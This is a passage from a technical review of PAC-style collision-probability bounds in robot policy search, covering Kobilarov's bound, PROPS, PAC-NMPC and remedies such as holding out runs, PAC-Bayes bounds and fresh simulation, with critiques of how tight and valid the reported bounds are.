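where λ is a preset number between 0 and 1. The result never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.05, a ratio of 1 stays at 1, a ratio of 2 becomes 1.9 and a ratio of 1,000 becomes 19.6. Like Catoni's function, this lowers large weights and so introduces a bias of its own, but one that they can bound. They use the corrected ratios to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the policy parameters improves performance fastest.

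If a single constant bounds e^D2 for every pair of policies the search could produce, reusing a window of ω iterations provably reduces the number of runs needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about ω, ignoring logarithmic terms. Under this assumption, old batches never become useless, so there is no trade-off in choosing a window. Gaussian policies can easily violate the assumption. If their means drift by 0.2 standard deviations per iteration, e^D2 is 1.04 after one iteration, 55 after ten and nearly nine million after twenty.

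Their practical version therefore estimates each old batch's divergence and weights the batch roughly in proportion to 1/√(e^D2). Old batches lose weight more slowly than under the 1/e^D2 rule that minimises Kobilarov's margin.

In one experiment, a policy balanced a simulated pole on a cart, and every update used the same total number of runs. With a window of eight iterations, only an eighth of those runs were new. A method without reuse needed 1.9 to 2.1 times as many new runs to reach the same performance as a window of two, 3.7 times as many as a window of four, and 6.5 to 7.1 times as many as a window of eight. Old runs were thus nearly as useful as new ones with a window of two, but somewhat less useful with a window of eight.

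Reuse saved runs but required more computing, because smaller batches mean more updates for the same amount of data. With 128 runs per update, the time rose from 38 seconds without reuse to 102 seconds with a window of eight. This would hardly matter on a physical robot, where a single run can take longer than that.

They also tested a window of eight on a simulated running robot with neural-network policies. Their method learned faster than equal weighting and about as fast as the balance heuristic, so the heuristic's bias evidently did little harm there. Some bias in the gradient is acceptable in policy search as long as the policy keeps improving, but the same bias in a collision estimate could invalidate the bound.

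In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) study windows of past iterations in PPO, a learning method that limits how much each update can gain from changing the policy. They derive lower bounds on the improvement from one update, both for equal weights and for the balance heuristic. Each bound includes a penalty for how far apart the policies in the window already are, which the current update cannot reduce. With the balance heuristic, this penalty never falls as the window grows. They conclude that the policies in the window should stay close to one another.

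Two earlier variants of PPO address this trade-off differently. GePPO adapts the size of its updates to the distance between the current policy and the earlier ones, while SARD-PPO adaptively discards old samples.

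## When the same runs choose the policy and certify it

Kobilarov's proof assumes that the new policy is fixed before any of the runs take place. His loop breaks this condition because step 2 computes the new policy from the observed costs and step 3 uses the same runs to bound that policy's cost. The optimiser moves towards gains that did well in these runs, some of them by luck, and that luck lowers the estimate without lowering the true collision probability.

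Kobilarov's loop updates the policy, but in his conclusion he writes that he derived bounds "for fixed policies" and suggests a PAC-Bayesian approach to get more general ones. A NeurIPS reviewer called the analysis "half-complete" because it did not consider how the update and the bound work together. Kobilarov replied that he had developed the bound only to certify policies, whichever algorithm produced them. This does not answer the objection, because every such algorithm learns from the runs.

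*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) separates three tasks that use old data: evaluating one given policy, selecting the best policy from a finite list, and learning a policy from an infinite class. It says evaluation is like measuring a classifier's error on test data, and learning is like fitting the classifier on training data. Kobilarov proved a bound for evaluation, but his loop applies it to a learned policy.

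### How large the selection effect is

Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies in 200 runs each, and every policy has a true collision probability of 10%. Each policy collides about 20 times on average, but the lowest count among the 20 policies averages 12.5. If the engineer picks the policy with the fewest collisions and estimates its collision probability from the same runs, the estimate will average about 6%, although the true probability is 10%.

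A tight confidence bound often fails here. The exact 95% upper limit for a binomial count falls below 10% if a policy collides 12 times or fewer. The probability of this is 3.2% for a policy chosen in advance, but 48% for at least one of the 20 policies.

Kobilarov's bound is wide enough to hold in this example. Its margin for 200 direct runs is 17.3 percentage points, so the bound for the luckiest policy is about 23%. The bound can never be too low when the true collision probability is smaller than the margin, because the margin is added to an estimate that cannot be negative.

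The margin is not always wide enough to keep the bound above the true collision probability. In one example, a planner has 100 parameters and 1,024 runs, and half of all runs collide by chance, whatever the parameters are. The colliding runs still have a slightly different average plan from the others. If the optimiser moves the mean of the policy distribution one standard deviation away from the colliding runs' average, the reweighted collision rate drops to about 32% in a typical batch. Adding the 12.6-point margin gives a bound of about 45%, but the true probability is still 50%. A shift of about one standard deviation minimises the bound. With self-normalised weights and the best direction for them, the bound is about 47%.

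The effect grows with the number of parameters, because more parameters give the optimiser more ways to find a chance pattern. With three gains, 2,000 runs and a true rate of 10%, the same kind of shift lowers the estimate by only 1.2 points, compared with a margin of 9.0 points. So the point robot's bounds probably hold in practice, although the proof does not cover them.

### Dependence between batches is a different problem

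Successive batches also depend on each other, but the proof still works if the policy under evaluation is fixed. Given everything that happened before a batch, its runs are new draws from a known distribution, so their reweighted costs still have the right expected value. Statisticians call this a martingale argument.

No such ordering exists when the optimiser chooses the new policy after seeing all the runs. The policy then depends on the same outcomes that are used to estimate its collision probability. An example with a single run shows the difference. A robot picks controller A or B with equal probability, and each controller collides half the time. The new policy always uses the same controller if the run was collision-free, and always uses the other one if the run ended in a collision.

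After a collision-free run, the estimate is 0 because the cost is 0. After a collision, it is 0 because the new policy never uses the controller that collided, so the likelihood ratio is 0. The estimate is therefore always 0, although the true collision probability is 50%. If the engineer had decided beforehand to evaluate "always A", the estimate would be 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 50%.

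### PROPS: an optimiser that minimises the bound

Kobilarov's second use for his bound was to design new search methods. Sheckells, Garimella and Kobilarov did this in 2017 with PROPS (PAC Robust Policy Search). By their description, PROPS keeps the loop of runs and updates but changes step 2 so that the new policy minimises the bound.

Many older methods similarly minimise an estimated cost plus a weight times the distance from the previous policy, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Engineers often tune this weight by hand, as Polevoy and colleagues explain in their first PAC-NMPC paper. In PROPS the weight is α, and the minimisation sets it along with the policy.

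Gradients show what the objective does to a Gaussian policy with mean μ and covariance S. Differentiating the robust estimate from n runs with respect to μ gives

(1/n) · Σⱼ ψ′(α·ℓⱼ) · ℓⱼ · S⁻¹(ξⱼ − μ), with ψ′(x) = (1 + x)/(1 + x + x²/2).

A step against this gradient moves the mean away from runs with a high reweighted cost. For very large weights, ψ′(x) falls like 2/x, so no run can push with a strength of more than 2/α. The divergence term has the gradient

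(α/L) · Σᵢ bᵢ² · e^D2ᵢ · (2Sᵢ − S)⁻¹(μ − μᵢ),

which pulls the mean back towards the means μᵢ of the earlier policies. The pull is weak for small moves and grows faster than exponentially for large ones.

With plain likelihood ratios, every run that has a positive cost pushes the mean away, including good runs. The optimiser can lower the estimate simply by moving to where there are few runs, and only the divergence term stops it. With self-normalised weights w̄ⱼ, and leaving ψ aside, the gradient becomes

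Σⱼ w̄ⱼ · (J(τⱼ) − Ĵ) · S⁻¹(ξⱼ − μ),

where Ĵ is the weighted average cost. Runs that are better than average now attract the mean and worse ones repel it. This is a likely reason why Polevoy and colleagues use self-normalised weights during optimisation, even though Kobilarov's proof does not cover them. An engineer could optimise with these weights and calculate the final bound with plain ratios.

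Like reward-weighted regression, PROPS accounts for collisions only through the cost. For their car, Sheckells and colleagues penalised acceleration, distance from the centre of the track, deviation from the target speed and closeness to obstacles, with a much higher penalty within a certain distance of an obstacle. Of the eight parameters, three control the steering and two control the speed. The other three are a limit on sideways acceleration, the distance at which the car reacts to an obstacle, and how far it then moves aside.

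### The actor-critic version

*Actor-Critic PAC Robust Policy Search* (2019) introduced AC-PROPS, a version that learns from single time steps instead of whole runs. It replaces the cost of a run with the negative advantage of an action. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the earlier policy would do on average from the same state. A run of 100 steps then provides 100 values instead of one, so the method should need fewer runs.

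Sefati, Mishra and colleagues use AC-PROPS in *Robust Policy Search for an Agile Ground Vehicle Under Perception Uncertainty*. The robot never observes an advantage directly, so AC-PROPS estimates advantages with a learned value function, which predicts the future reward from each state. A setting lets the user trade bias in this estimate against variance. The objective has the same three parts as in PROPS, and Sefati and colleagues call the minimised bound a certificate of future performance.

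An upper bound on the negative advantage is a much weaker certificate than a bound on collision probability. It shows at best that the new policy improves on the old one, and an improved policy may still collide in 20% of runs. If the value function is wrong, the bound applies to the wrong quantity. Steps from the same run are also not independent, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 separate runs.

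Sefati and colleagues used AC-PROPS to train two policies for a car driving among pedestrians. Only one policy accounted for uncertainty about the pedestrians' positions and intentions. In 100 simulated tests, that policy never entered the region where a pedestrian might be, while the other entered it in five. Both policies completed ten episodes on the real car. Since both were trained with AC-PROPS, the experiment shows the value of modelling uncertainty about pedestrians but doesn't show whether minimising a bound helps.

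### PAC-NMPC: minimising the bound several times a second

Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short manoeuvre from the robot's current state, executes the start of it and plans again. PAC-NMPC applies the idea of PROPS to each of these plans. In the first version, Polevoy and colleagues use the following steps:

1. Take the previous plan, remove the part that the robot has already executed, and extend the end with zero inputs. Keep the spread above a minimum so that the search can still explore.
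2. Draw 1,024 plans from the resulting Gaussian, calculate feedback gains for each one, and simulate each plan with random disturbances.
3. Find the mean, the spreads and the α that minimise the cost bound plus γ times the collision bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the planning time is up, then execute the mean plan with its feedback gains.

A graphics processor makes this fast enough. With 0.2 seconds per plan, the simulated car averaged 54 rounds of sampling and optimisation, and the real car's onboard computer completed 10.

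In the 2026 version, Polevoy and colleagues require the bound on constraint violations to be at most 10%, whereas the first version only penalised a high bound. The aircraft's planner starts its search from a proposal by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. If that proposal violates a constraint, the planner starts from its previous plan instead. The network needs camera images as input, so a second network predicts the images the depth camera would capture from future positions.

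In each round, PROPS and PAC-NMPC use the same runs to choose a plan and to bound its collision probability, and they hold none back. The aircraft's plans have more than 40 parameters. The bound could therefore be too low, but this risk is smaller in the methods' usual operating range. With 1,024 runs, the margin is at least 7.6 percentage points, so the bound cannot be too low for a plan that collides in, say, 3% of runs.

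### What minimising the bound achieved

Kobilarov told the NeurIPS reviewers that he would add a comparison between minimising the bound and minimising the ordinary estimated cost, but the published paper only analyses reward-weighted regression. The first PAC-NMPC paper made the comparison on a simulated car that had to pass two obstacles. Minimising the bound gave a lower expected cost and a lower collision probability than minimising the estimated cost with a KL penalty. Minimising the bound also did better than RA-MPPI, a sampling planner that penalises the average of the worst outcomes. This is the most direct evidence that the bound is a good objective, but it comes from a single task.

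The 2026 paper has broader tests. The table shows the results for a simulated car in two sets of 100 random environments, one with scattered obstacles and one with concave traps. A violation means the car came within 0.5 metres of an observed obstacle or left the permitted speed range. In the remaining trials, the car got stuck.

| Method | Success, scattered | Violation, scattered | Success, traps | Violation, traps |
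|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 90% | 7% | 82% | 16% |
| MPPI with learned value function | 70% | 23% | 55% | 36% |
| PAC-NMPC with simple distance cost | 76% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| PAC-NMPC with map and route planner | 89% | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| PAC-NMPC with learned value function | 97% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

MPPI (model predictive path integral control) averages sampled plans, giving more weight to those that score better. It had the same value function, planning time, horizon and number of samples per round as PAC-NMPC, and it used a fixed penalty for violations. The differences of 23 and 36 points in the violation rates are far too large to be due to chance. But the bound does not fully explain them, because standard MPPI plans a sequence of inputs, while PAC-NMPC plans a controller that corrects for disturbances along the way.

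The PAC-NMPC rows show how much the results depend on the rest of the system, since all three versions minimise the same kind of bound. With the simple distance cost, the car never violated a constraint but got stuck in more than half of the traps. With the route planner, the car sometimes followed a path through obstacles it could not yet sense and detected them too late. The two rows without violations don't rule out a small violation rate, because a controller that violates constraints in 3% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a violation.

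On the real car, in 20 environments, the learned controller alone succeeded in 85% of trials and violated constraints in 15%. PAC-NMPC succeeded in 95% and got stuck in the rest. Polevoy and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained for a car with a different wheelbase. The learned controller's violation rate doubled to 30%, while PAC-NMPC still had no violations but got stuck in 20% of trials.

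The aircraft was harder to control. In 100 simulated rooms, PAC-NMPC with the learned networks reached the goal without violating an obstacle constraint in 90% of trials, compared with 81% for the learned controller alone and 85% for PAC-NMPC with a map and a route planner that avoids unseen space. Success fell to 3% when Polevoy and colleagues removed the learned starting plan, and to 11% when they replaced the learned camera prediction with a geometric one. Minimising the bound therefore helps little if the search starts from a poor plan or relies on a poor prediction.

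They then added a horizontal bar to each room, an obstacle that was not in the networks' training data. The learned controller's success rate dropped to 46%, while PAC-NMPC achieved 76% with either the learned networks or the map. PAC-NMPC with the learned networks succeeded in eight of ten real environments, and each of the other two methods succeeded in four. With so few flights, that gap could be due to chance.

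### Holding runs back

The simplest fix is to certify a policy with runs that did not influence it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built an algorithm that does this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They point out that if a program tests two policies on the same data, each with an error probability of at most δ, and returns one that passes, its overall error probability can be as high as 2δ. A search considers far more than two policies, so its error probability can be much higher.

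Their algorithm therefore randomly assigns a fifth of the runs to training and the rest to testing. It uses the training runs to choose one candidate policy, then tests that candidate once on the test runs. If the lower bound on the candidate's performance reaches the level the user asked for, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a policy below the required level is at most δ, even if the search chose a poor candidate.

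The search can use the training runs to predict the lower bound, given the number of test runs. It returns the policy with the best predicted performance among those it predicts will pass. Thomas and colleagues found that, with little data, this tends to pick a policy that looks exceptional on the training runs and then fails the test. To prevent this, they restrict the search to mixtures of the candidate and the initial policy, and use cross-validation on the training runs to decide how far the search may move from the initial policy.

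Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the lower bound. One is a concentration inequality that needs no extra assumptions. The others are Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies. In 100,000 trials with heavy-tailed data and a 5% error level, the bound from the inequality was never wrong, which suggests it is much looser than necessary. The bootstrap bound was wrong in about 5% of trials at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. They call algorithms that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because their error rate can exceed the chosen level δ for some distributions.

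The inequality's cut-off for large values is chosen with a twentieth of the data, and the bound is calculated on the rest. Splitting the data the same way would solve the problem of choosing α for Kobilarov's bound. Setting aside 100 of 2,000 runs widens the margin only from 5.5 to 5.6 points, whereas searching over a list of ten values widens it to 7.3.

In Kobilarov's loop, every batch has to be split. Suppose the optimiser uses 100 of the 200 runs in each batch, and the engineer keeps the other 100 out of every update. All policies, including the new one, then depend only on the runs the optimiser used. Given those runs, the 1,000 held-out runs in a window of ten batches are independent draws from known distributions, so the proof applies exactly. The divergences are also known before anyone looks at the held-out costs, so the formula for the best α is valid.

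Holding back half of each batch for certification raises the smallest margin from 5.5 to 7.7 points and makes the updates noisier. Holding back four fifths, as Thomas and colleagues do, gives a margin of 6.1 points but leaves the optimiser only 40 runs per batch to fit the nine numbers of the point robot's distribution. To keep both 200 runs for the update and a margin of 5.5 points, the robot would need 400 runs per iteration.

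The held-out runs must not influence any decision about the search. If an engineer sees a disappointing bound and changes the cost function or the learning settings, the next policy depends on the held-out runs. Each repetition of the whole procedure also adds another chance of error. Thomas and colleagues first stated that the error probability over k repetitions is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ.

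Another option lets the optimiser use every run, but only after a delay. The optimiser proposes a policy from older batches, the engineer certifies it using only the newest batch, and the optimiser receives that batch only after certification. Older batches cannot contribute to the bound because they influenced the proposal. With 200 runs, the smallest margin is 17.3 points, so this option suits large batches better.

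Researchers still use sample splitting for such decisions. The driving program in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a new policy only if a bootstrap lower bound on that policy's performance, computed from separate test data, exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also splits the data, and falls back on a baseline policy when the learned policy abstains.

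### Testing several candidates

*CSPI-MT* (2024) studies policies that treat a case when a score passes a cut-off. It observes that a single candidate often fails its test when the data are noisy and the improvement is small, so it tests several cut-offs on the held-out data, with bounds that hold for all of them simultaneously.

The union bound also keeps Kobilarov's bound valid for the chosen policy if the engineer lists the candidates before looking at the certification runs. At 95% confidence, 20 candidates widen the margin by a factor of 1.41, exactly as much as losing half of the runs would. In the example with 20 equally bad policies, the union bound gives each exact limit an error probability of 0.25% instead of 5%, which reduces the chance that any of the 20 limits is too low from 48% to below 3%.

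### PAC-Bayes bounds for all policies at once

An optimiser that adjusts continuous parameters chooses from infinitely many policies, so a union bound over a finite list does not cover it, but a PAC-Bayes bound does. The engineer fixes a probability distribution P over policies, called the prior, before seeing the data. With probability 1 − δ, the bound then holds for every distribution Q over policies at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. The bound becomes looser as Q moves away from P.

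Kobilarov's proof extends to this case in a few steps. For a policy θ fixed in advance, the proof shows that

exp( αn·[J(θ) − Ĵ(θ)] − nα²·V(θ)/2 )

has an expected value of at most 1, where V(θ) is the average of b²·e^D2 for θ over the window. The same is then true of its average over all θ drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, this average stays below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. A standard inequality limits how much the average of the exponent can grow when Q replaces P: it is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average under P. For all Q at once, this gives

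E_Q[J(θ)] ≤ E_Q[Ĵ(θ)] + (α/2)·E_Q[V(θ)] + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(αn),

where E_Q is the average over policies drawn from Q. Compared with Kobilarov's bound, the main change is that KL(Q‖P) joins log(1/δ). As in his proof, α has to be fixed beforehand.

This bounds an average over policies, but a robot needs a bound for one policy distribution. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows how to get the second from the first, using data from systems that choose among many actions. If the policy is a mixture of simpler policies, and its estimate is the same mixture of their estimates, then a bound on the average is also a bound for the mixture. Gaussian policies meet these conditions, and so do several ways of limiting large likelihood ratios. An estimate that uses Catoni's function is not such a mixture, but one can use the plain reweighted average instead, which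 is never below the robust estimate.

For the point robot, a Gaussian over gains is a mixture of slightly narrower Gaussians whose centres are scattered around its mean. P and Q are then distributions over these centres. The table compares the margins for three gains and 2,000 runs at 95% confidence. It covers the case where all earlier policies are the same, only the mean changes, and the engineer chose the best α and the best width for the narrower Gaussians in advance.

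| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Policy fixed in advance | Half of the runs held out | PAC-Bayes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 points | 8.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 1.0 | 9.0 points | 12.8 points | 18.1 points |

PAC-Bayes is better for small updates because it uses every run both to choose the policy and to certify it. For larger updates, holding out half of the runs is much better. The shift is measured from the prior, which the engineer must choose before any of the runs in the window, so ten small updates in the same direction can add up to a large shift.

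Tighter bounds may improve on these figures. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) derives bounds for likelihood-ratio estimates when the data-collecting policy can change from round to round, as it does in policy search. Robotics researchers have also used PAC-Bayes bounds to certify controllers for unseen environments, an approach that Polevoy and colleagues cite as related to PROPS.

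### New runs in a simulator

If the runs come from a simulator, the simplest fix is to simulate new runs of the finished policy. These runs did not influence the choice of policy and do not require likelihood ratios, so the engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality. With 200 new runs the margin is 8.7 points, half the margin Kobilarov's bound gives for the newest batch alone. With 1,024 runs it is 3.8 points.

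Certifying the plan with a new sample would suit PAC-NMPC. The simulated car's planner runs 54 rounds in 0.2 seconds, so one more sample of 1,024 trajectories would take about 2% of the planning time. On the real car, which runs ten rounds, it would take about 10%. The new sample could use the mean plan, which the robot actually executes, so the bound would apply to that plan instead of a whole distribution of plans. If the plan failed this check, the planner would need a fallback plan, and testing several plans would require a correction for the number of tests.

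Sheckells and colleagues could have done the same with their car. Another 1,000 runs of the finished policy would have added 8% to their 13,000 simulated training runs and reduced the smallest margin on the collision probability from 7.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

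## How close the bounds came to measured collision rates

Kobilarov, Sheckells et al., and Polevoy et al. all calculated their bounds from the same runs that shaped the policy, so the proof does not strictly cover their results. New runs of the finished policy can still show whether the bounds held in practice, and Polevoy et al. made this check for PAC-NMPC. When the new runs came from the same simulated model that the planner used for its own runs, fewer than one in 200 bounds on collisions or other constraint violations were too low. Kobilarov's 2015 plots do not appear to include this check. In both papers, margin makes up more than half of each reported bound, so the bounds depend on the number of runs at least as much as on the robot's safety.

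### The point robot

The point robot's first policy collided in about 30% of its runs. Kobilarov's upper bound on the collision probability fell below 10% over about 28 iterations of 200 runs each, with a window of up to ten iterations. He expected more samples and iterations to lower it further. He does not state the confidence level for this example, but he used 95% for his flight examples.

Kobilarov's plots show the bound with two other curves, labelled "empirical" and "robust". The empirical curve is more likely the reweighted average of old runs than the share of fresh runs that collided, because he calls that average the "empirical cost" when he derives the bound. The empirical and robust curves also nearly coincide, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers complained that several legends in the draft listed three lines although only two were visible. Two estimates from the same reweighted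 runs would overlap like this. The collision rate in 200 fresh runs would scatter visibly around the robust estimate, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for a policy that collides 5% of the time.

If the empirical curve comes from the old runs, its closeness to the bound shows only that the margin was small. The bound is the robust estimate plus the margin, so the gap between the two curves would be the same even if the estimate were badly wrong.

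After calculating the bound for a new policy, Kobilarov ran that policy 200 times in the next iteration. He could therefore have tested each bound against the collision rate in the next batch without any extra runs. That rate's standard error of 1.5 percentage points is small enough to reveal a bound that is far too low.

The bound fell over the iterations partly because the policy became safer and partly because the window was filling up with batches of runs. At 95% confidence, the smallest possible margin is 17.3 points with one batch of 200 runs and 5.5 points with ten batches. The bound could therefore fall by almost 12 points without any improvement in the policy.

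### The simulated quadrotor

Kobilarov's harder example simulates a quadrotor flying through a cluttered virtual town at an average of 20 metres per second. He fitted the simulation's model to experiments with a commercial quadrotor. Random forces represent wind gusts and the effects of nearby walls. Their standard deviation is 3 newtons in each direction, and a force of that size would accelerate a vehicle of about one kilogram at roughly a third of gravity. The quadrotor also starts with an error in its estimated position.

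A route planner supplies a series of waypoints, a standard feedback controller steers towards them, and a separate term pushes the vehicle away from obstacles. The policy parameters are again kp, kd and ko, the gains the controller is most sensitive to. Each iteration has 200 runs, the window covers five iterations, and the confidence level is 95%.

The first policy collided in more than 50% of its runs. Kobilarov's text says the collision probability fell to around 15% after a few iterations, but the figure caption says less than 10%, and he does not explain the difference. The two figures would agree if 15% were the upper bound and the caption referred to the estimate. With 1,000 runs, the bound is at least 7.7 points above the estimate, so a bound of 15% implies an estimate of at most 7.3%. If 15% were the estimate, the bound would be at least 22.7%.

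Kobilarov thought the bound was still too high to be practical and wrote that he only wanted to illustrate how it behaves. He also suspected that his controller was unsuitable for flying so fast through such a tight space.

One reviewer thought a starting collision rate of 50% was very high and asked for evidence that hand-picked gains could not do better. Kobilarov replied that the starting gains give stable flight when there are no disturbances and the obstacles are simple and convex. He wanted to show that complex obstacles and strong disturbances cause many collisions with these gains, so the policy has to adapt. The improvement from over 50% is therefore relative to an untuned controller and might look less impressive against a tuned one, but this does not affect the bound's accuracy.

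### Random goals on a campus map

In the third example, the same quadrotor crosses a map of a university campus. It must stay below 100 feet and may not fly over buildings. Each run has a different goal, drawn uniformly from the northern edge of the map. Kobilarov reports that the search converged to similar values as before, with a lower collision probability because there was more open space, but he gives no figure for that probability.

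Drawing the goal at random makes it part of the natural randomness, like the wind. Kobilarov writes that the bound then applies to any future goal in that environment, but it limits only the collision probability averaged over goals. Suppose the quadrotor collides in 80% of runs to the 5% of goals that lie behind a narrow gap, and in 1% of runs to the others. The average is about 5%, so a bound of 10% would be correct, but an operator who sent the quadrotor only to goals behind the gap would still see it collide in about 80% of runs.

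### The reviewers on tightness

The reviewers disagreed about how tight the bounds were. One wrote that the tightness was "not very clear", while another found the bounds close to the empirical results. A third asked for a fuller discussion of the plots, saying that they seemed to show something interesting but it was hard to tell exactly what. Kobilarov answered that the empirical tests suggest the bound "can be tight".

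His answer is reasonable if tightness means a small gap between the bound and the estimate. For a safety decision, the gap between the bound and the true collision probability matters more. A bound can be close to the estimate and still lie below the true value, and only new runs can show whether it does.

### A simulated car with fresh runs

After the PAC-NMPC planner had calculated its bounds, Polevoy and colleagues checked them by simulating new runs. They compared the bounds with Monte Carlo estimates, their term for the average cost and the share of collisions in those runs.

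The first test was a single two-second plan for a car that started at one metre per second and had to reach a point three metres ahead, passing one circular obstacle on its left and another on its right. The optimiser ran for 500 rounds, with 1,024 simulated runs per round and a window of five rounds. The bounds on collision probability were lower for plans with feedback gains, which correct the car's course as it drives, than for plans with a fixed sequence of inputs. Feedback kept the simulated cars closer together, which made collisions less likely. Each round took 15.9 milliseconds without feedback, and feedback added only 2.6 milliseconds.

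In the main test, the car drove continuously along a looping route past circular obstacles, making a new 1.2-second plan every 0.2 seconds. The bound on the collision probability was 5% or less at every planning interval. The Monte Carlo estimate exceeded the bound in one of 482 intervals, which covered about 96 seconds of driving. Because the bounds were set at 95% confidence, up to 24 such failures would have been acceptable.

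This is a good result, but the bound could hardly have failed in most of the intervals. With 5,120 runs in the window, the margin is at least 3.4 percentage points, so the bound is correct for any plan with a true collision probability below 3.4%. Only intervals with a higher true probability test the bound, and Polevoy and colleagues do not say how many there were. If there were 20 such intervals, one failure among them would be a 5% failure rate.

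The one failure is also more surprising than it looks. Suppose the planner had fixed a plan in advance, the plan's true collision probability was 5%, and all 5,120 runs came directly from it. The bound would be too low only if fewer than about 1.6% of the runs collided, which is more than 11 standard errors below the expected share. Bad luck of this size practically never happens. There are three likelier explanations:

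- The optimiser chose the plan using the same runs, so the plan may have fitted chance patterns in them.
- The self-normalised weights, which Kobilarov's proof does not cover, may have made the estimate too low.
- The check itself may have been noisy. If it used only 100 fresh runs, a plan with a true collision probability of 1.5% would collide in 5% or more of them about once in 56 checks.

The planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds, but Polevoy and colleagues sent the simulated car interpolated commands 50 times a second. They assumed that the bounds would still hold at this higher rate.

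### A hundred random environments

In 2025, Polevoy and colleagues tested a larger variety of situations by driving the simulated car through 100 random environments with scattered obstacles. The planner used a neural network to estimate the cost still to come after each 1.2-second plan. Because such estimates can be wrong, the planner switched off a different random selection of the network's neurons in every simulated run. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, makes the estimates vary, and the variation serves as a measure of the network's uncertainty.

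The window, batch size and confidence level were the same as for the first simulated car. At every planning interval, Polevoy and colleagues compared the bounds with 1,024 new runs, each with its own random selection of neurons. The estimated cost never exceeded its bound. The estimated probability of a violation exceeded its bound in 0.34% of intervals, or about one in 290, while a 95% confidence level permits one in 20. The average bound was below 5%.

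Violations in this experiment included colliding, coming too close to an obstacle, leaving the permitted speed range, and ending a plan in a position from which the network predicted a higher remaining cost than at the start. A bound on the probability of any violation also holds for collisions, but the check does not show how close the bound was to the collision probability alone.

The 0.34% in the 2026 paper by Polevoy and colleagues comes from the same experiment. They include the earlier results for comparison with their newer work on an aircraft.

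In an example drive from these tests, the collision probability rose as the car approached obstacles and never fell to zero, because the simulated motion was always noisy. The tests therefore covered a range of risks, but the published average does not show how many plans had a risk above the margin.

### A real car and an aircraft

Polevoy and colleagues also ran the first version of PAC-NMPC on a one-tenth-scale car, with the planner running on board. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the obstacles were simulated. The planner modeled random disturbances as a mixture of three Gaussians, fitted to 2,500 measurements of the car's motion. With a window of two rounds, the bound on the collision probability never exceeded 10% and was above the Monte Carlo estimate at every planning interval.

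These estimates again came from the simulated model, even though a real car was driving. The comparison therefore tests the calculation of the bound, not the model of the car. Testing one bound physically would require starting the car in the same state many times and letting it finish the same plan each time. In normal driving, the planner replaces each 1.2-second plan after 0.2 seconds, so the car never finishes one. A policy that stays the same for whole runs is easier to test, and Sheckells and colleagues compared their bound for such a policy with 200 runs of a real car. Their result depends on how well the simulator matched the vehicle.

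The aircraft was a model aeroplane with a wingspan of 24 inches (61 cm) that flew five laps of a square course with obstacles. Its state had 17 numbers, compared with five for the car, and its disturbance model came from 2,000 measurements. Using only the latest round of 1,024 runs, Polevoy and colleagues obtained bounds of around 10%, above the Monte Carlo estimates.

Polevoy and colleagues show the bounds and the Monte Carlo estimates for the 2026 paper's larger, camera-equipped aircraft in one of ten test environments. The bound on violations rose sharply at one point because noise in two consecutive depth images looked like a nearby obstacle. One flight is not enough to estimate how often the bounds fail.

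### How much of each bound is margin

The table compares each reported bound with the smallest margin that its sample size allows at 95% confidence. The last column is the bound minus the margin, which is the highest estimate compatible with that bound. For the quadrotor, the table includes both of Kobilarov's figures as possible bounds.

| Experiment | Runs in the window | Smallest margin, points | Reported bound | Highest possible estimate |
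|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 2015 | 2,000 | 5.5 | under 10% | 4.5% |
| Simulated quadrotor, 2015 | 1,000 | 7.7 | about 15%, or under 10% | 7.3%, or 2.3% |
| Simulated car, first PAC-NMPC paper | 5,120 | 3.4 | at most 5% | 1.6% |
| One-tenth-scale car, first PAC-NMPC paper | 2,048 | 5.4 | at most 10% | 4.6% |
| Aircraft, first PAC-NMPC paper | 1,024 | 7.6 | around 10% | about 2.4% |
| Simulated car in random environments, 2025 | 5,120 | 3.4 | under 5% on average | 1.6% on average |

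In every row, even the smallest possible margin makes up more than half of the reported bound. The actual margin is wider because the policies in the window differ, so its share of the bound is larger.

The bounds also follow the number of runs more clearly than the difficulty of the task. The two experiments with 5,120 runs have the lowest bounds, at 5%. The number of runs could explain most of the difference between the aircraft's bound of 10% and the simulated car's 5%, so the difference doesn't mean that the aircraft was twice as likely to crash. If the aircraft's estimate was 2.4%, the same estimate from 5,120 runs could have given a bound as low as 5.8%.

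The large margins also explain why the Monte Carlo estimates exceeded the bounds only 0.2% and 0.34% of the time. Kobilarov's formula allows for the case in which every run collides, but the estimate varies far less when only 1% or 2% of runs do. These low rates are a sign that the bounds were looser than a 95% confidence level requires.

### More runs and a narrower range of costs

The simplest way to bring the bound closer to the estimate is to use more runs. Kobilarov suggests doing this for the quadrotor by either collecting larger batches or reusing more old ones. Going from five batches to ten would reduce the smallest margin from 7.7 to 5.5 points, if the older policies are similar enough to the new one. Keeping five batches but increasing each from 200 runs to 800 would halve the margin from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

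The range of the costs also affects the bounds. In their 2025 experiments, Polevoy and colleagues normalised the costs of the runs before optimising, "to achieve tighter PAC bounds". This also tightens the bound on violations, because PAC-NMPC uses the same α in both bounds.

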